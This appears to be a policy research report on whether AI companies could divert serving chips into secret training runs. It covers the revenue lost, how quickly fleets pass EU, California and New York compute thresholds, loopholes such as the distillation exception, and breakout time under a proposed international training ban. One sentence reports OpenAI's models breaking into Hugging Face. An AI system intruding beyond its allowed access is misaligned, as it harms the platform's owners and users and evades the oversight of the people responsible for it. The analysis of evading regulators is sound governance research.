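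The rental market gives a second way to value the same chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, uses a financial model to estimate that a 100-megawatt data center filled with Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month by selling computing time. At 1,200 H100e per megawatt, that is about $2.30 per H100e-hour.

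Short-term prices are higher. In mid-October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions and was advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a late-November price of $9.52 an hour for the B200, a Blackwell chip that counts as about 2.5 H100e.

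| Basis | Price per H100e-hour | 3 million H100e for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's average revenue | $1.90 | $13.7 billion |
| Long contracts, at 2025 prices plus 30% | $1.70–$2.10 | $12–15 billion |
| Carnegie model | $2.30 | $16 billion |
| H100, transactions | $2.74 | $20 billion |
| H100, advertised | $3.53 | $25 billion |
| B200, late November | $3.80 | $27 billion |

On these figures, OpenAI would lose less in sales by closing its service for 100 days than it would pay to rent the same number of chips, 3 million H100e, at short notice. It probably could not rent that many anyway, since they make up 7% to 9% of all AI chips running in the world.

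The result depends heavily on the share of OpenAI's fleet that serves users, which OpenAI has not published for 2026. If that share were only 27%, each serving chip would bring in $3.00 to $3.80 an hour, and diverting it to training would cost about as much as renting one.

### Why the first chips cost least

In spring 2026 AI companies were short of chips and had to choose which uses to restrict. Tech Brew (2026) reports that OpenAI closed its Sora video model, partly to free computing capacity, and set daily limits on one of its subscriptions to prevent very long sessions. Google had limited free access to Gemini 3 after a surge in demand. Anthropic metered use between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays. Those hours make up 18% of the week, which suggests that Anthropic's serving chips had spare capacity for much of the rest.

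Free users pay no subscription fees, so a company loses little money at first by cutting their service, although doing so also reduces advertising income and the number of people who might later pay. Taking capacity at night costs even less, but it requires a training method such as Decoupled DiLoCo.

Making everyone wait a little longer can free chips too. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. For requests of 8,000 tokens with answers of 1,000, and B users at once, an ideal rack takes about

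**869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds**

to finish a batch of answers. With 200 users that is 0.97 seconds, and with 800 it is 1.27 seconds. An operator that moved 800 users from four racks to one would free three-quarters of its chips, and each user would wait 31% longer. Beyond about 870 users the rack's arithmetic units are fully busy and crowding gains nothing more. Real racks are slower than this, and operators short of chips have probably crowded them already, so the remaining gain may be much smaller.

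No company has published how its revenue falls as it withdraws chips. As an illustration, suppose the share of revenue lost is the square of the share of serving chips withdrawn. Marginal revenue then starts at zero, equals the average when half the chips are gone, and reaches twice the average for the last chip. For OpenAI's 3 million serving H100e over 100 days, the results are:

| Serving chips withdrawn | Training compute gained, FLOP | Sales lost, in proportion | Sales lost, square rule |
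|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | $1.4 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 25% | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | $3.4 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 50% | 5.2 × 10²⁷ | $6.9 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 75% | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | $10.3 billion | $7.7 billion |
| 100% | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | $13.7 billion | $13.7 billion |

Half of the serving chips would be enough for a training run about as large as the biggest the trend implies for the end of 2026. Using them would cost the company around $3 billion to $7 billion in sales, plus about two weeks of lost sales while it switched the chips over.

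Diverting chips that have not started serving customers would sacrifice even less revenue. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, which would add roughly 25% every two months. Its revenue did not grow in October and November. The new chips may have gone to research, or customers may have received more computation for the same money, but either way OpenAI could probably have used the added capacity for a training run without losing much of its existing revenue.

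### Anthropic's serving chips earn far more

Anthropic had to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. In the first half of the year, it took in $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on computing for customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts total compute spending for those six months at $8.9 billion. Serving customers therefore accounted for about 27% of compute spending.

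Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for R&D computing and infrastructure, which cannot be part of a total of $8.9 billion. The $8.9 billion is more likely to be the compute bill, because it is close to the sum of the $5.6 billion reported for the second quarter in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and the roughly $3 billion in press reports for the first. The $9.7 billion probably includes other costs.

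Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly, but the share of its compute used for serving fell. By Epoch AI's reading of press reports, the company spent $2.7 billion on serving and $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, so serving made up about 40% of the total.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is $183 million a day, or $18.3 billion over 100 days. If 27% of Anthropic's 2.2 to 2.7 million H100e served customers, each H100e used for serving brought in $10 to $13 an hour, at least five times OpenAI's average. The difference may come partly from OpenAI's many free users and partly from errors in the serving shares used for the two companies.

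| Source of 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's serving chips | $1.3 billion in lost sales |
| H100s rented at $2.74 an hour | $1.9 billion |
| Anthropic's serving chips | $7–9 billion in lost sales |

Anthropic would therefore be foolish to take chips from customers while it could still rent others or pause some research. Closing its service completely would give it only about 37% more compute for R&D and training. Its purchases fit this reasoning. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute for a single quarter because demand had exceeded its long-term capacity, even though short-term compute costs more.

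Penalties would probably be minor. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came from business customers who pay for what they use, and many of their contracts let them leave with little or no notice. If Anthropic stopped serving them, it would lose their fees but would often have little to refund. But it has been moving customers to multi-year contracts with minimum spending, and in June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver. Breaking those contracts could be more expensive.

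### How the cost has moved

Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold while its cost of serving customers grew 2.35-fold. Each dollar of serving compute brought in about $1.10 in the first period and $6.80 in the second, so taking a dollar's worth of compute away from customers became about six times as expensive.

Growing demand is one likely reason. Epoch AI's study of the compute crunch estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens grows 3.4-fold a year, for a fixed model and request length. Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year, based on similar growth in the number of tokens Google processes and in a count covering all providers.

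There was plenty of capacity for short questions, but possibly already too little for agents. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell chips installed at the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000, which are typical of long agent tasks. It estimates demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

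Epoch AI stresses that the demand figures are uncertain. Token counts mix search summaries, which take little compute, with programming work that takes much more, and nobody outside the companies knows the size of the models that produce the tokens. OpenAI's revenue has also been flat, so a worldwide trend may not hold for any one company.

Rental prices suggest the same conclusion as the token estimates. The price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, an increase Epoch AI attributes mainly to purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI. Prices had not clearly peaked by late November. The B200's rental price rose 4.7% in one week, while the newer B300's fell 5.7% to $10.85 per GPU-hour.

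A shortage leaves less idle capacity to divert, so even the first chips taken may be serving paying customers, which raises the cost of diversion. But the company can also recover some of the lost revenue by charging more for the remaining service, as long as customers have no better alternative. If it halved its service and customers accepted a 40% higher price, its revenue would fall by only 30%.

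### Customers who leave and what the new model earns

If OpenAI lost 10% of its revenue for three years after a 100-day interruption, that would cost it another $15 billion, more than the interruption itself. Nobody has measured what share of revenue it would actually lose.

Mild rationing seems to do little harm to revenue. Anthropic was already metering peak-hour use in April, yet its second-quarter revenue was about 2.5 times its first-quarter revenue. But its rivals were rationing too, so customers had less to gain by switching. A company that stopped serving customers while its rivals kept going would probably lose many more of them. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing after customers received GPT-6.2 poorly, and Google's latest model was gaining market share at about the same time, which suggests that customers switch quickly when they see something better.

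The new model could repay the loss. OpenAI would need 27% more revenue for one year to recover $13.7 billion, or about 55% more if half of each additional dollar went to serving. These increases look less extreme when compared with OpenAI's recent shortfall. Its annualized revenue was about 20%, or some $12.5 billion, below what it had expected, and Forlini attributes at least part of that gap to GPT-6.2. If a larger training run turned a disappointing model into a successful one, it could pay for a 100-day closure in roughly a year. But more compute might not have fixed GPT-6.2, and a company has to commit its chips before it knows how good the model will be.

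Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate what companies will pay to avoid delay. In their model, opening a 100-megawatt data center a year late costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of its life-cycle value, which is more than doubling the price of electricity would cost. A three-month delay costs $178 million, although the site would earn nearly $600 million in three months of full operation. The delay costs less than the missed revenue mainly because a site that opens late also closes late, so it earns much of that money later.

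Chips already in service keep aging while they train, so diverting them permanently loses most of the revenue they would have earned from customers. Measured by lost revenue, keeping customers waiting for new capacity is cheaper than taking away capacity they already use. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues also describe how a developer can gain from getting more computing power sooner, because it can train a stronger model, which brings in customers and helps build the next one.

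### Who would bear the loss

OpenAI and Anthropic, which have outside investors, could each pay for one diversion of serving capacity. OpenAI has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a source who spoke to Forlini. But it expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, so losing $13.7 billion in sales would come at a bad time. The lost sales would roughly double its operating loss, which Landymore gives as $13.5 billion for the latest quarter.

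Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before a share sale raised another $81 billion. In the third quarter it made an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion, or 11% of revenue. With no revenue and the same costs, it would have lost about $15 billion that quarter. It has also committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing in the coming years, and must pay for much of it whether or not it uses the chips.

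Shareholders might react more strongly than the lost sales alone would justify. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it went public, and by early December the shares had risen 45%. A 1% fall from that level would erase about $22 billion of market value, more than 100 days of revenue. Investors would also ask whether the company could still finance its next chips. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest laboratories plan deployments that cost far more than their current profits.

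**A large cloud company.** Google, Microsoft and Amazon have other income, and $13.7 billion is less than 2% of the $770 billion that Epoch AI expects the largest cloud companies to invest in 2026. But their investment was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter, so they have less money to spare than their size suggests. The revenue they would lose also depends on which part of the business the chips come from. Google, for example, would lose rent and might owe compensation to customers such as Anthropic if it took chips from its cloud business, and it could damage its most profitable business if it took them from search or advertising.

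A government could treat the lost sales as a security expense. Closing both OpenAI's and Anthropic's services for 100 days would cost $32 billion in sales, or 13% of the $244 billion a year that Berg and Ho took as the scale of a modern Apollo program. Whether the government or the companies bear that loss depends on the compensation the government owes them.

The loss to the country would be larger than the loss to the companies, because many customers value the service at more than they pay for it. Customers can switch providers when one company closes, but they couldn't if a government took every large fleet at once. Businesses that rely on AI for programming or customer service would then have to stop that work or do it by hand.

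### Is lost revenue enough to prevent a diversion?

Anthropic's behavior suggests that lost revenue would not always stop a company from using its reserve. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent almost three-quarters of its compute budget on R&D, while each dollar of serving compute brought in $6.80. If additional serving chips had earned anything near that average, the company could have made billions more by moving chips from research to customers. Instead it restricted paying customers at peak hours.

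Either additional serving chips would have earned much less than the average, so withdrawing some would lose little revenue, or Anthropic valued its research more than the immediate sales and already gives up revenue to build better models. Technical limits may explain part of its choice, since chips cannot always move between jobs for six hours a day, but probably not all of it. Tech Brew also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would rather lose customers in the short term than risk bankruptcy by overestimating demand.

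Lost revenue would probably deter a company from taking all its serving chips away from customers. The last chips serve its most valuable customers, and losing them could hurt the company for years. For the first quarter or half of the chips, the lost revenue is small enough that technical obstacles and the doubtful value of a larger run probably matter more. Lost revenue would be even less of a deterrent to a government that feared losing a race.

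The companies already have the data to replace the square rule with a measured curve of marginal revenue. OpenAI knows how many chips it freed by closing Sora and how many subscribers left in the following weeks. Anthropic knows how much use it turned away at peak hours and how many of the affected customers later spent less. Each case would give one point on the curve. To fill in the rest, an outsider would need hourly figures for how much of the serving chips' time goes to free users, subscribers and business customers, and the revenue from each group.

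## What a reserve does to rules based on training compute

The main laws on advanced AI place extra duties on developers whose training compute exceeds a set threshold. These thresholds still cover the leading developers, but they give regulators little or no warning that one of them is about to train on its reserve of serving chips, because a training run on one million H100e can pass even the highest threshold in about three days.

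### Three laws

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since August | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| First report on a model | Within two weeks of knowing it will pass | By release | By release |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

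**European Union.** The European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate a model's total compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate passes the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, but they do not need its approval to start training.

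A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must meet the duties while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

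These duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, so a company that trained a model only for its own use would probably not have to notify the Commission.

**California.** Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". The law does not require any developer to announce a training run, but a frontier developer must publish a short report by the time it releases such a model. The report must cover matters such as intended uses and supported languages, but it need not state the amount of compute. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks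 from using their models internally.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of a frontier model and imposes similar reporting duties. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists their names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not their chips or planned training runs.

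The fines are small compared with the other costs of a diversion. At OpenAI's revenue of about $50 billion a year, a fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion, while diverting half of its serving chips for 100 days would cost it roughly $3 billion to $7 billion in sales. California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue.

### What counts toward the total

The European Commission counts almost all computation that improves a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data that isn't made public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. Chips that switch from serving users to generating training data therefore add to the total. Read literally, the rule also counts the computation used to answer paying customers if the developer later trains on those answers.

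Compute does not count if it was used for safety tests, failed experiments, training models that score other models' attempts, or generating publicly available synthetic data. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the output of a larger "parent" model, and the compute used to train the parent does not count either.

A developer with a reserve could exploit the exception for parent models. Suppose it uses the reserve to train a model with one trillion active weights, which takes 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and keeps that model to itself. It then uses the model to generate one trillion tokens of training data, which takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a small model with 30 billion active weights on 10 trillion tokens, including those, takes another 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The small model's total is 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU threshold, even though some of its training data came from a model trained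 with 350 times the threshold. The Commission could still designate the small model for its capabilities if it noticed them.

The California and New York laws count the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Neither mentions synthetic data, so it is less clear whether they count the compute used to generate a model's pre-training data.

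### How fast a fleet passes the thresholds

At 16-bit speed and 40% utilization, one million H100e perform 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Dividing each threshold by that speed gives

**10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10²⁰) = 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours**

**10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10²⁰) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days**

| Chips | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ | Compute in two weeks, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 2.9 days | 29 days | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
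| 1 million | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 4.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 million, roughly OpenAI's serving chips | 2.3 hours | 23 hours | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |

Under all three laws, 8-bit arithmetic could cut these times by up to half.

In two weeks, a million H100e could do about as much computation as all of Grok 4's training. Suppose a company that has rehearsed the switch from serving to training decides on such a run and starts training two days later. It could notify the European Commission as late as 14 days after the decision and still meet the deadline. By then the run would have used 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 41 times the EU threshold.

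A bigger reserve makes the two-week deadline less useful because the same run finishes sooner. When that notice arrives, a 100-day run would have 88 days left, enough time for regulators to ask questions. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP on six million H100e takes only 24 days, so half of it would be over.

California's schedule is slower still. A million H100e could complete about 30 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, one after another, between two quarterly summaries. Those summaries cover the risks of using models, so they might not mention a run in progress.

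A developer does not need a large fleet to pass either threshold. About 2,900 H100s reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, and 29,000 reach 10²⁶. Renting them for that long at the mid-October price of $2.74 an hour per chip would cost about $19 million and $190 million, respectively. The reserve instead changes how much time regulators have, and how far past the threshold a run can go before anyone outside the company hears of it.

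### What an overseer would see beforehand

A developer that builds a new training cluster gives outsiders months or years of warning. It orders chips, signs power contracts and puts up buildings that satellites can photograph. A run on serving chips produces none of these signs, because the chips are already installed and drawing power.

If a company diverted chips from serving to training, customers might notice slower answers, tighter usage limits or the sudden retirement of older models. A chip shortage has the same effects, as it did in spring 2026, so these changes are poor evidence of a diversion. The company could also avoid most of them by starting with newly delivered chips.

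Employees would know much sooner. SB 53 protects staff who report a substantial danger or a violation of the act, but only if their job involves managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who reassigns servers might not qualify. An unannounced training run also breaks no rule in California, so even staff in those jobs would be protected only if they had reason to think the run was dangerous. The EU opened a confidential channel in August for people who work with AI developers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

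The same article describes how much regulators depend on companies for information. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November. If the regulator learned of a break-in at another company from a blog post, it could easily miss an internal decision to reassign chips.

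### Reports on capacity and on planned runs

A report on total capacity would show how quickly a developer could complete a large training run. If a developer reported three million H100e used for serving, an overseer could calculate that it would need a day to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and 48 days to match the largest run that the trend implies for the end of 2026. The overseer could then set notice periods based on those times. But the report would not show when the developer was about to start a run.

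A report on planned runs would show intent and could come much earlier than a report on a finished model. OpenAI prepared for GPT-4.5 for about a year before the final run. A company that repeated a known recipe on its reserve might prepare for only a few weeks, but it would still know the chips, the model and the intended length before training began, so it could estimate the training compute. European developers are already supposed to make this estimate. Moving the deadline from two weeks after the estimate to two weeks before training starts would give the Commission advance warning with the same paperwork.

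Because plans are easy to hide or change, the two kinds of report would work best together. If a developer reports six million H100e, and its customers and declared research account for four million, an inspector knows to ask about the other two million. The inspector would learn little from either report alone if the company lied about how it used the chips.

The United States briefly had rules of both kinds. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and since revoked, required developers of the largest models to report planned as well as ongoing training. It also required owners of clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, to report their location and computing power. Only machines in a single data center counted as one cluster, so a serving fleet spread over many smaller sites could have stayed below the limit at each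 site.

New York may be able to bring back capacity reports without a new law. The office that enforces the RAISE Act decides what else the disclosure statement must contain, and it can consider further reporting requirements. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner after a material change. A fleet that grows fourfold a year is 16 times as large after two years, so the office would need to specify how much growth counts as a material change.

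California's Department of Technology must also recommend, by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions in the state's law. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute works well for advance notice but poorly for verification, because outsiders cannot see how much of a fleet was used to train one model.

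### Ord's argument about where the compute goes

Notice periods matter less if the most important computation happens outside the training run. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that this is increasingly true. Much larger pre-training runs had brought only modest gains since GPT-4, perhaps because developers were short of good data. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, improved when given more computation per question. Ord concludes that developers are shifting from larger pre-training runs to running models for longer, and that the effect on thresholds depends on where they do so.

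If a developer uses the extra computation to answer customers, a model trained below a threshold can perform like one trained above it. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might use 10,000 times more compute per answer and match a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. A developer could do this for a few important tasks long before it had enough computation to do it for all of them.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more compute per answer is equivalent to three to ten times more pre-training compute. A 10,000-fold increase in compute per answer would therefore be equivalent to between 81 and 10,000 times more pre-training compute. At the low end, Ord's example model would perform like one trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still below the American threshold. Gains also tend to stop after compute per answer has grown by a few factors of ten,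 and extending that range takes considerable research.

A large fleet could easily supply the computation. Suppose a model has as many active weights as Beam and normally writes 10,000 tokens per task. If it wrote 10,000 times as many, each task would take about 13 H100-hours at 10% utilization. A million H100e could finish nearly two million such tasks a day, and a threshold on training compute wouldn't apply because there would be no training run.

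The other possibility is that developers run models for longer inside their own training programs. The simplest way is to have a reasoning model write high-quality data for the next pre-training run. Ord thinks this would mostly bring back the old pattern of ever larger training runs, for which compute thresholds work well.

In a more powerful version, the developer improves a model's answers by letting it compute for longer, trains a new model to give answers of that quality quickly, then repeats both steps with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way in 2017. After 40 days it had a playing-strength rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Even without searching ahead, it scored 3,055. Ord stresses that the method may not work as well for language models, and that no laboratory was known to have succeeded with it.

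This internal use counts toward the EU total, so the final model would probably pass the threshold. Ord worries that the duties take effect only when the model reaches the EU market. Until then, a company could make its best model much more capable without anyone outside the company knowing.

A serving fleet is well suited to this kind of hidden progress because generating training data is much like answering customers. An operator could move chips to it a few racks at a time, and an outside observer would have difficulty detecting the change from the site's power use or network traffic. The operator could also skip most of the long preparation that a giant pre-training run needs.

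Ord's premise about pre-training looks weaker than it did in October 2025, because Musk's account of the 10-trillion-weight model at Colossus 2 suggests that at least one developer was still scaling up its pre-training runs in 2026. But this does not weaken the argument about internal use, since a larger model can also generate better training data.

*The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, goes further and argues that rules centered on training are already out of date. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and matched the reported performance of o1. This is good evidence that a capable model can fall below both thresholds.

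The poster proposes that developers declare the most computation a model can use per request, test for dangerous abilities at that level, and keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. Testing at the maximum seems the most useful of these. A limit per request does little to constrain agents, since one task can involve hundreds of requests, as Caparelli Piochi points out. The limit also wouldn't reveal how many chips a company was using for its own purposes.

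### The case for keeping thresholds

Ord does not want to abandon thresholds. The most capable models will probably still be ones that took a great deal of training, because these gain from longer computation too. Regulators also need some way to choose which models to examine, and a compute threshold is easy to apply. The Commission prefers it because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. That matters to a small regulator such as the EU's evaluation unit, which had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

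A threshold works as a first filter if it includes the developers that matter and leaves out most of the others, even if it doesn't predict a model's abilities exactly. The leading developers train well above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a secret run on their serving chips would not remove them from the law's reach. SB 53 already requires a large developer that has trained one frontier model to have a risk framework and summarize its internal risk assessments. A reserve is a bigger problem for the parts of each law that depend on learning about a particular model in time.

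More models exceed the compute thresholds each year. In 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (plausible range 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030. The lower European threshold covers more models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass it and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

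A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would keep the number of covered models small. Epoch AI's middle projection has only 11 models a year above such a threshold by 2030. If the largest run at the end of 2026 used 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's serving chips could pass that in about five days, so raising the threshold this way would reduce the regulator's workload without giving it much more warning.

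Ord suggests adding a lower threshold for models that developers have prepared to use a lot of computation per answer, but notes that this would complicate a simple rule. Regulators could also rely more on tests of what models can do. The AI Act allows this by letting the Commission designate models by capability, but SB 53 has no such provision. For models kept inside a company, Ord sees more promise in rules that apply to the developer as a whole, and in requiring companies to disclose what their systems can do now and how they plan to improve them.

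These suggestions fit the reserve problem well, because a company would gain less by hiding a training run if its duties no longer began with a particular run. The existing threshold could still determine which companies have those duties.

### What the heads of the laboratories propose

Leaders of the companies with the largest reserves have also suggested rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would let the government block risky training, require risk assessments and outside testing, and put evaluators inside the laboratories. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

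A hidden reserve would seriously weaken the power to block training, because a government cannot stop a run it does not know about. The evaluators are the obvious people to find it, but they would need to see how the company assigns its chips as well as test its models. If the waiting period restricts only what the new model may do, the company can keep training during the wait. In 60 to 90 days, three million H100e could perform 6 to 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than the largest run that the trend implies for the end of 2026.

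Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on ability instead. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that laboratories would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed people, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

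This approach has an advantage over a compute threshold because it does not depend on which chips trained the model or how many were used. Developers can also forecast perplexity from smaller runs, so they could give notice before they reached a limit. But someone still has to measure the model, and a company that trained one in secret could choose not to submit it. Perplexity also stays the same however long a model computes before it answers, so it would not capture the gains that Ord describes.

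Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. He also warned that limits on perplexity would push labs to do more reinforcement learning. If he is right, such limits would make a reserve more valuable, because reinforcement learning is one of the easiest kinds of training to run on serving chips.

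## Breaking out of an international limit on training

The laws in Europe, California and New York let a company train a model of any size, provided it reports on the model and manages the risks. Some researchers want an international agreement that would ban very large training runs. Any large serving fleet could be used to break such a ban, because its chips are already installed and running. How much this matters depends on breakout time, the time from a party's decision to break a limit until it has what the limit is meant to prevent.

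### Breakout time

The term "breaking out" comes from nuclear arms control. A country that enriches uranium for power stations can use the same centrifuges to make material for a bomb. In a 2015 agreement with six other countries, Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. The negotiators chose the limits so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for one weapon, which would give other governments time to notice and respond.

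For a limit on AI training, the corresponding sum is

**breakout time = switching time + run time + time for any further research**

and the limit protects the other parties only if

**breakout time > time to detect the breach + time to respond**

The comparison with uranium fails in three important ways. Iran reached a one-year breakout time partly by sending most of its enriched uranium abroad. A similar reduction in AI chips would cost far more, because tens of millions already exist and many serve paying customers. Second, AI models already help their developers build the next ones, while enriched uranium doesn't speed up further enrichment. The research part of the breakout time can therefore shrink even if nobody breaks the rules. Third, nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model, whereas physicists know roughly how much uranium a bomb takes.

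### The agreement drafted at MIRI

The most detailed proposal for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Its researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary. The United States and China would lead the agreement together, and each could veto decisions.

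| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors from both countries must approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

These caps are very low. Beam's first phase of training used more than three times the main cap, and Grok 4 used about 500 times as much. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the caps, people could keep using those models but could do little further training on them. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody can predict which model will be dangerous, and because training methods improve over time, so the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model.

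The draft would also require each country, within 120 days, to move every group of chips larger than 16 H100e into sites it has declared to the coalition. Most large data centers could stay where they are, under their present owners. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

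Companies could continue to serve existing models at the declared sites, with inspectors present. Scher and colleagues argue that existing services are useful, and that the right to keep running them gives countries a reason to join. Inspectors can also check that nobody is training a new model much more easily than they can check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models could contribute much to building a superintelligence, so it seemed safe to let them run. That judgment is now the weakest part of the argument, because models have since taken over a growing share of AI research.

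The website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a companion treaty with the same caps as the MIRI draft but a looser approval rule. Under the treaty, a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may go ahead if the international authority does not answer within 30 days. The MIRI draft requires written approval from both countries' inspectors.

### How fast a fleet passes the cap

At 16-bit speed and 40% utilization, one million H100e pass the main cap after

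**10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10²⁰) = 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes**

With the faster arithmetic and higher utilization that MIRI's researchers assume, the run would take 17 minutes. Switching the chips from serving to training would take longer, probably a day or two even for a company that had rehearsed.

The draft's procedures for resolving disputes are much slower than this. A government that receives a request for clarification has five days to answer, and in that time the same fleet could perform 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The coalition's council must agree unanimously to inspect a suspected site, and the host country then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, which is long enough for the fleet to perform 35 times as much computation as the cap allows. At first the council's only members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection on its own territory, though a refusal would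 alarm the other.

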